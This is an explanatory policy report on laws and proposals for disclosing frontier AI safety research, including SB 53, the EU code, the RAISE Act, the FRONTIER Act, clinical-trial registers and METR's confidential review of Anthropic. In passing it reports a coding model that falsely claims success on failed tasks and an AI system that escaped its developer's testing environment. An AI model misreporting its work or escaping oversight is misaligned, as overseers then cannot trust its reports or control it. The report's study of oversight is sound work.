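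The exception for trade secrets is broad enough to cover most useful alignment techniques. An early version of New York's bill, published by the New York State Senate, defined a trade secret in the usual American way, as information that has economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it, and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. The 5,000 examples that fixed the coding model would qualify if the lab guarded them. Even without the exception, the lab would probably not have to publish the examples, because the law requires labs to summarize risks, not to disclose methods.

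SB 53 may not require publication of the 8% figure. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without human supervision, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. A coding model that misreports its work or a chatbot that gives bad advice to a suicidal user would rarely meet this definition. SB 53 therefore does not cover most of the practical safety work that OpenAI reportedly keeps unpublished.

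### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models in Europe. One way to meet them is to follow the voluntary code of practice that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must show in other ways that it complies with the Act.

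The safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to METR, signatories must manage risks from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. SB 53 has no equivalent for harmful manipulation, so research on whether a chatbot can manipulate voters could matter to European officials even if California officials never asked about it.

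Officials learn much more than the public under the code. A company must give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework. It must also send a detailed report on each model, explaining how it assessed the risks and why it considers them acceptable. The report is due by the time the model goes on sale in the EU, but the company can have up to 15 more working days if it supplies an interim report and the office believes the company is acting in good faith.

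The public gets summaries, and only as far as publication is "necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". A company may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that is at least as safe as one it has already assessed under the code. This public duty is weaker than California's, which has no such exemption for new models.

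### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and the legislature amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's SB 53. According to METR, the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish a framework and a report on each new model, and may redact them on grounds much like those in SB 53. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the confidential reports.

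New York's law requires more detail in the framework than California's does, which could give outside researchers more to compare. It also requires companies to report incidents sooner. Unlike SB 53 and most similar laws, it has no whistleblower protections, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* pointed out.

| | SB 53 | EU code and AI Act | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations | Systemic risk, presumed over 10²⁵ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
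| Heaviest duties | Revenue above $500 million | All providers of such models | Revenue above $500 million |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
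| In force | Since January 2026 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | From January 2027 |

The EU's fines come from the AI Act and not from the code, so they also apply to companies that refused to sign.

### Bills before Congress

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House with four colleagues on 23 July. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft that Obernolte and Trahan had released in June.

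The bill would create three levels of duty. Every developer with a model above 10²⁶ operations would publish a transparency report at or before deployment. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would need continuing assessment by a government-licensed organisation.

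The yearly audit would check whether a company had followed its own framework. The licensed organisation would judge whether the framework and precautions were good enough, by asking whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A company with a weak framework could pass the audit but fail the organisation's review, which has no equivalent in SB 53.

The June draft defined large developers by revenue alone, with a threshold of $500 million, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The new spending test covers companies that invest heavily before they have much revenue. But the upper levels apply only to companies that meet both a revenue test and a spending test, so a company that spent $20 billion and sold almost nothing would have to provide only the basic transparency report and incident reports.

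Auditors would see unredacted records, although a company could stop them from copying documents or make them read everything on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company would publish a summary and a redacted copy. If it redacted anything, it would have to send the full version to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, so officials could check whether a redaction justified by public safety actually hid an embarrassing result. California only requires the company to keep the full version.

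In another respect the bill would allow more secrecy than SB 53, because it adds "risk-prevention mechanisms" to the grounds for redaction. This would keep the details of filters from attackers, but alignment techniques also prevent risk, so a company could redact them from its report without claiming they had commercial value.

The bill's rules on incidents have the same limits. When the sponsors introduced it, Representative Erin Houchin mentioned an AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment, and said that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Under the bill, though, the developer would report to the Under Secretary in confidence within 72 hours. The Under Secretary would give Congress and the president anonymised,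 combined figures once a year, starting in 2028. Officials would find out quickly, but other labs might not learn enough to look for the same fault.

The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties of this kind. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. The June draft had a similar clause that would have expired after three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the summary of the July bill mentions no expiry. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the June draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it unchanged and wanted it to override less state law. The sponsors of all three state laws want to go beyond disclosure and have asked companies for an independently verified agreement on the pace of development, according to *Lawmakers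 Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Sen. Scott Wiener's office.

OpenAI supports the bill's requirement for independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, but the bill may not pass. In September 2026, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared a committee over the summer had reached the House floor by then, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that Congress had essentially run out of time to act before the November elections. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

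Three other proposals would require different kinds of disclosure.

- A House bill of 25 June would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).
- A proposal from the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn combines public transparency reports with regular reports to the Department of Homeland Security, and would let employees report incidents anonymously.
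- The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) would direct the Federal Trade Commission to set rules on public information about models' training data and algorithms.

The last bill comes closest to requiring the disclosure of research, because an alignment technique often consists of particular training data and a way of using it. How much it would reveal depends on the commission's rules. A list of broad categories of data would not let another lab repeat the retraining of the coding model.

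### Did Google break its promise over Gemini 2.5 Pro?

Google's delayed report on Gemini 2.5 Pro is a useful test of how reliable voluntary promises are. Google published a short model card three weeks after it opened the public preview in March 2025. In May it said a fuller technical report would follow once the final version was available to everyone. It published a longer report in late June, about three months after the public could first use the model.

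In August, sixty British lawmakers accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. They argued that Google had broken the Seoul commitments, and objected to the delay, the lack of detail about outside testing, and the company's refusal to confirm whether bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute had taken part. One signatory, Lord Browne of Ladyton, warned of a dangerous race if leading companies treated such commitments as optional.

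A spokesperson for Google DeepMind told Fortune that the company stood by its testing and reporting and was keeping its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. The spokesperson also confirmed that the AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5.

The White House commitments promised a report on every significant public release, but neither they nor the Seoul commitments set a deadline for public reports. Google could therefore argue that publishing late did not break its promise. It would have more trouble arguing that the White House commitments did not cover Gemini 2.5 Pro, since it had advertised the model as beating its competitors by "meaningful margins". OpenAI's decision on GPT-4.1 is easier to defend on those grounds, because OpenAI said that its own reasoning models outperformed GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

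The lawmakers had a stronger case on outside testing. In the Seoul commitments, companies agreed to explain how governments and others take part in assessing their models, but for months Google would not confirm whether the British institute had taken part. When it did, the statement revealed nothing obviously dangerous or commercially valuable, so it is hard to see which of the Seoul exceptions would have justified the delay.

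The letter asked Google to count a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers and give the dates of their tests. SB 53 now meets the request for a timetable by requiring large developers to publish their report by the time they deploy a model. It partly meets the request about outside testing, because developers must disclose the extent of that testing but need not give the dates.

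Under both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, making a model available mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. A company might therefore argue that releasing a model as a "preview" is a public test. That would be a poor defence if anyone could use the model for ordinary work, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but no court has settled how large or how long a preview can be before it counts as deployment.

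The size of the penalty would matter too. If three weeks' delay counted as one violation of SB 53, it would cost at most $1 million. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, or roughly $1 million every 80 seconds. The FRONTIER Act treats each day as a separate violation, so the same delay could cost up to $21 million. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of worldwide revenue, would be about $12 billion. But the code's deadline applies to the report to the AI Office, and Google could have requested an extension covering most or all of the three weeks.

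### Enforcement in 2026

The first well-known accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's own framework required safeguards against misalignment for such a model, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that they were required only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, but acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

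The dispute shows how hard it can be to enforce a framework that a company writes for itself. The state would have to prove what OpenAI had promised before it could prove that OpenAI had broken that promise. Only California's attorney general can bring such a case, not the Midas Project or an outside researcher. Still, the Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had published both its framework and a system card for the model.

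As of early December 2026, no fine under SB 53 or the EU's new powers appears to have become public. The Commission has had those powers for only four months, and it can ask a company for documents or changes before fining it.

The American government's strongest action against a frontier lab in 2026 came in June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The department allowed them back on 1 July. LawAI cited the episode as evidence that the country needed a transparent and legally sound way to deal with dangerous models. Export controls can keep a model off the market, but they don't require the government or the company to publish the evidence behind the decision.

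## Could publication be required, or unpublished research be checked by outsiders?

Existing laws make companies publish policies and test results but mostly do not cover the research itself. Some proposals would require or reward its publication, and others would let a trusted outsider examine it in private. Few governments or companies have tried requiring or rewarding publication in AI, so the best evidence on compulsory publication comes from medicine.

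### A legal duty to publish

*On closed-door AI safety research* suggests a law that would require companies to publish safety research under certain conditions, perhaps with independent third parties deciding what they must release. A broad duty to publish would reveal more than any other proposal, including commercially valuable techniques such as fixing the coding model with 5,000 examples. Companies would lose whatever advantage those techniques gave them, and the government would need experts who could tell when a company was hiding something.

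The essay also raises the main objection, that companies might do less safety research or relabel it as capabilities research. Suppose a lab does 100 safety projects a year and publishes 45. A new law then requires it to publish everything it labels as safety research, except the 10% that would be dangerous to release.

| Lab's response | Safety projects carried out | Projects labelled as safety | Projects published |
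|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 100 | 100 | 45 |
| Complies fully | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Relabels 40 projects | 100 | 60 | 54 |
| Drops 40 projects | 60 | 60 | 54 |
| Drops 60 projects | 40 | 40 | 36 |

Outsiders would see 54 publications whether the lab had relabelled 40 projects or dropped them, but if it had dropped them, its own models would also lose the benefit of that work. If the lab cut its safety research by more than half, outsiders would get less published research than before the law.

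If labs had to publish their safety research, they would probably relabel research that improves their products as something else, because they need that research anyway. They could more easily drop work on distant catastrophic risks, which earns them little. Labs have the weakest commercial reasons to withhold this work, so a broad duty to publish might discourage research that they would have published voluntarily.

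A narrower law could, for example, require a company to publish any serious fault it finds in a released model, along with the fix. This duty would apply however the company labelled the project, but the company might avoid looking for faults, so the law would also have to specify some of the tests.

### Registers and the example of clinical trials

A register of studies lists each study's question and method before anyone knows the result. If the result never appears, outsiders can see that it is missing.

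Medicine adopted trial registers because companies and researchers were publishing their successes and leaving out their failures. In June 2004 New York's attorney general sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline for concealing studies of its antidepressant Paxil in children and teenagers. The company paid $2.5 million to settle and agreed to post summaries of its trials. That September the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would stop publishing trials whose organisers had not registered them before enrolling patients.

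In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared published papers on 12 antidepressants with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had received all 74 trials. In the published papers, 94% of the trials appeared to have succeeded, but the FDA's analysis found that only 51% of all 74 had. The researchers could make this comparison only because companies had to send the FDA their failed trials too, and no regulator holds a similar file of AI safety studies.

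A 2007 US law requires the organisers of most drug and medical device trials, except small, earliest-stage ones, to register them within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. Organisers normally have to post results within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome, and the law originally set fines of up to $10,000 a day. Many did not comply at first. In 2015, Monique Anderson and colleagues reported that only 13% of 13,327 trials had posted results within a year, and 38% had posted them at any time.

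Stricter rules on reporting trial results took effect in January 2017. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 trials that were due to report under them and found that 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. Companies complied more often than universities and hospitals. At the time of the study, in 2020, the FDA had not fined anyone for breaking the rules.

Even imperfect registration may have led researchers to report results more honestly. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin studied large trials of heart disease treatments funded by one American institute. Of the 30 trials from before 2000, when the US register opened, 17 showed a benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 afterwards. Other changes in medicine could explain part of the drop, but researchers who had declared their main outcome in advance could no longer choose whichever one looked best.

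#### What would count as a study in AI?

A clinical trial is easy to recognise because it has a written plan, a main outcome and patients, and an ethics committee has to approve it before it starts. An AI safety researcher can run 40 versions of an experiment in a week and change the question each time. Requiring an entry for every version would fill the register with trivia, but if the whole project needed only one, 39 failures could go unreported under an entry such as "ways to reduce deception".

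A lab could also run an experiment privately, then register and repeat it if the result was good. A drug company would struggle to do this because doctors and patients take part in its trials, but an AI experiment may leave no trace outside the lab's own computers. Medical journals helped enforce registration by rejecting unregistered trials, but an AI lab can publish on its own website.

A register would work better for the safety tests that companies plan before a release. Suppose a lab has promised not to release a coding model that falsely reports success on more than 5% of failed tasks, and the model's true rate is 8%. On a test of 100 such tasks, the model has an 18% chance of passing by luck. If the lab runs five separate tests and publishes only the best result, it has a 63% chance of being able to show a pass. If it had to register each test first, readers would know that four results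 were missing.

Public registry entries could reveal a company's plans to its rivals. A lab could instead file a hash, a short code calculated from the full entry. Anyone who later received the entry could recalculate the code and confirm that the lab had not changed the text. Outsiders would know from the start how many studies the lab had registered, which would help them estimate the share it publishes. But an entry could be too vague to be useful, and outsiders would not find out until the lab released it.

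### Embargo limits, payments and quick notes

A law could limit how long a company may hold back a finished safety paper. A six-month limit would stop companies from blocking papers indefinitely, but it would still allow the six-month embargo that Google DeepMind reportedly adopted. A company could also evade the limit by never calling a paper finished. Evasion would be harder if the six months started when the company released a model that used the finding, because the release is public. However, the law would then not cover failed methods or any work that never reached a product.

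Governments could instead pay companies to publish. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests tax breaks for published research that improves results on independent safety tests, to offset what the company loses. In the earlier example, a lab would have been $41 million worse off for publishing its fix for cheating on coding tests, so any larger payment would change its decision. But the government would not know that figure, and the lab would have an incentive to exaggerate it.

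Much of the money would also go to research that the company would have published anyway. Suppose a lab publishes 30 findings a year, and a payment of $5 million for each leads it to publish 10 more. The government would spend $200 million, or $20 million for each extra finding. Payment also reverses the incentive to relabel research, since companies would gain by describing capabilities research as safety research. And if the money depends on better test results, a company gets nothing for reporting that a popular method failed.

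Quick research notes would take much less work. The essay recommends company blogs and similar channels for early, uncertain results, and both Anthropic and OpenAI now have alignment blogs. Notes help most with small findings that are not worth a full paper. But a note that takes an afternoon to write may still wait weeks for approval, so a company would also need to shorten its publication review. For instance, it could let researchers post failed attempts to reproduce public results without asking a lawyer. Being able to publish notes would not make a company more willing to give away valuable research.

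### Telling outsiders whether their methods work

In December 2026 Necula proposed that labs routinely report what they find when they apply outsiders' methods to their own models, or look in those models for behaviour that outsiders have studied. The models that most worry outside researchers are the ones they know least about. Necula argues that without results from those models, outside researchers choose projects largely by their beliefs about what safety research should be. Necula expects the reports to take labs relatively little effort.

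Suppose a university team's lie detector catches 90 of 100 lies told by a small open model. A lab tries the detector on its best internal model, where it catches 12 of 100. If the lab reported this in one sentence, it could save the team a year of work, and rivals would learn almost nothing about how the lab trains its models.

The lab could still choose only methods that make its model look good, or try a method carelessly and report that it failed. An independent panel could pick the methods each quarter and require the lab to explain how it ran each one or admit that it didn't run it. Anthropic's list of recommended research directions gives outsiders some guidance in advance, but a team can't learn from it how its finished method performed.

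Labs could also let outsiders run the tests. *On closed-door AI safety research* proposes giving academic and independent researchers access to a model's full written reasoning under a confidentiality agreement. The lab would have to do more supervision, and it would find it harder to choose which results became public.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

The essay also suggests that auditors could read all of a company's safety research in confidence and certify whether the company was open enough about the important parts. METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is the best available test of such access, although METR examined the company's claims about risk rather than its publication decisions.

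Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said the company could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious people or was commercially sensitive. Instead, the company would give evaluators deep access and have them share "evidence and reasoned conclusions". *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that six METR staff received company hardware, workspace and almost the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis, but it could redact non-public information.

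#### How fast is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

METR published two documents on 5 November. For the first, a small METR team, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

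METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny also reported METR's guess that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

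Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could "accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It included a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

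Readers can therefore learn how METR worked, how uncertain it was and roughly what kinds of evidence are missing, but not whether that evidence fits a doubling better than an increase of 1.3 times, which METR said would not have surprised it. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another group of experts might have reached a different answer from the same files. Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions, but this is weak confirmation because the company had publicly called for slower AI development and was also preparing to sell shares to investors who might welcome rapid progress.

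#### The August risk report

The second document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers part of the risk report Anthropic published in August. METR read a private version as well as the public one. It agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

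*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the public version of the report described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Only someone who had seen both versions could have noticed the discrepancy, so confidential review exposed a misleading summary even though the evidence stayed private.

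METR had also criticised Anthropic in May, when METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. A staff survey had too few participants, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion partly because of later evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, but METR did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. Its earlier review of a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 did cover the redactions, because METR (2026) had received the full text.

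A reviewer's independence also depends on the terms of each review. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks and gave METR ten business days with the model. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, but Anthropic could edit it before METR approved the final text. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported wider doubts about evaluators' independence and the science they rely on.

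Testing a finished model would not have revealed what METR learned from internal records. In September 2026, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* argued that some of the worst dangers could arise while a company used a model internally, long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use. Apollo evaluates models and wants this kind of access, so it has a stake in the argument.

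### What governments can see

The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models before release, but companies take part voluntarily. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model in September, which led to fears in Britain that only Washington would review the most advanced systems. On 3 December, a minister said in a written answer that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models" before deployment (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). The answer did not list the models or mention any refusals.

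Members of Parliament have had less success. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted assessment. White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

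Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that reasons for keeping material from the public do not justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in private. Anthropic had already accepted that principle by letting METR see the material. It could still reasonably worry about leaks, since every extra reader adds some risk. Commons committees have a formal power to demand documents but few practical ways to punish a refusal.

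| Reviewer | What it receives | Can the company refuse? | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Internal data, documents and interviews | Yes | Conclusions, some evidence and a description of the redactions |
| AI Security Institute | Models before release | Yes | Selected test results |
| US government | Early access to models under a voluntary framework | Formally, yes | Little, because the framework is not public |
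| Commons business committee | The redacted assessment so far | Anthropic refused the first request | The letters between them |

A government institute can use classified information about weapons, which METR generally cannot. But METR has told the public more about what it found at Anthropic and what it could not reveal. An institute that reported only to ministers could help them make decisions but would do little for outside researchers.

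### When can a trusted reviewer replace publication?

An outside reviewer's verdict may be enough when people need the answer to a specific question. For example, a customer can find out whether false reports really fell from 8% to 1% without seeing the training examples. But the reviewer needs to choose which records to examine, understand them, and be able to publish an unwelcome answer.

Readers also have to know how strict the reviewer is. Suppose they think a lab's claim has a 70% chance of being true, and the reviewer approves 95% of true claims. If the reviewer also approves 20% of false claims, its approval raises the chance to 92%. If it approves 60% of false claims, the chance rises only to 79%. METR's public criticism of Anthropic is evidence that METR does not approve everything, but a few reviews are not enough to estimate its error rate.

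Ajeya Cotra of METR made a similar point in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), before the November assessment appeared. Cotra argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views and identify evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly. Cotra also doubted that the field was ready for simple verification, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are often too vague to confirm or disprove. A reviewer cannot settle such a claim by reading more files if nobody agrees on how to measure the risk.

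Confidential review is even less useful to people who want to use a method. An auditor could confirm that the 5,000 examples work, but another lab would still have to create its own. According to Cotra, competitors learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult. Researchers at AI companies read their rivals' system cards and risk reports for practical help with alignment training and monitoring, but find too little detail in them.

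A reviewer could help by judging each redaction as well as the company's conclusions. In the comments on *On closed-door AI safety research*, the essayist suggested that a trusted intermediary might decide which details of research with both safety and capability uses were safe to share. The reviewer could recommend releasing a training recipe but not the results showing how much it improved the model, or setting a date to reconsider. Reviewers with access like METR's could also run outsiders' published methods on internal models and report the scores, which would provide the feedback Necula wants without relying on the company to choose the tests.
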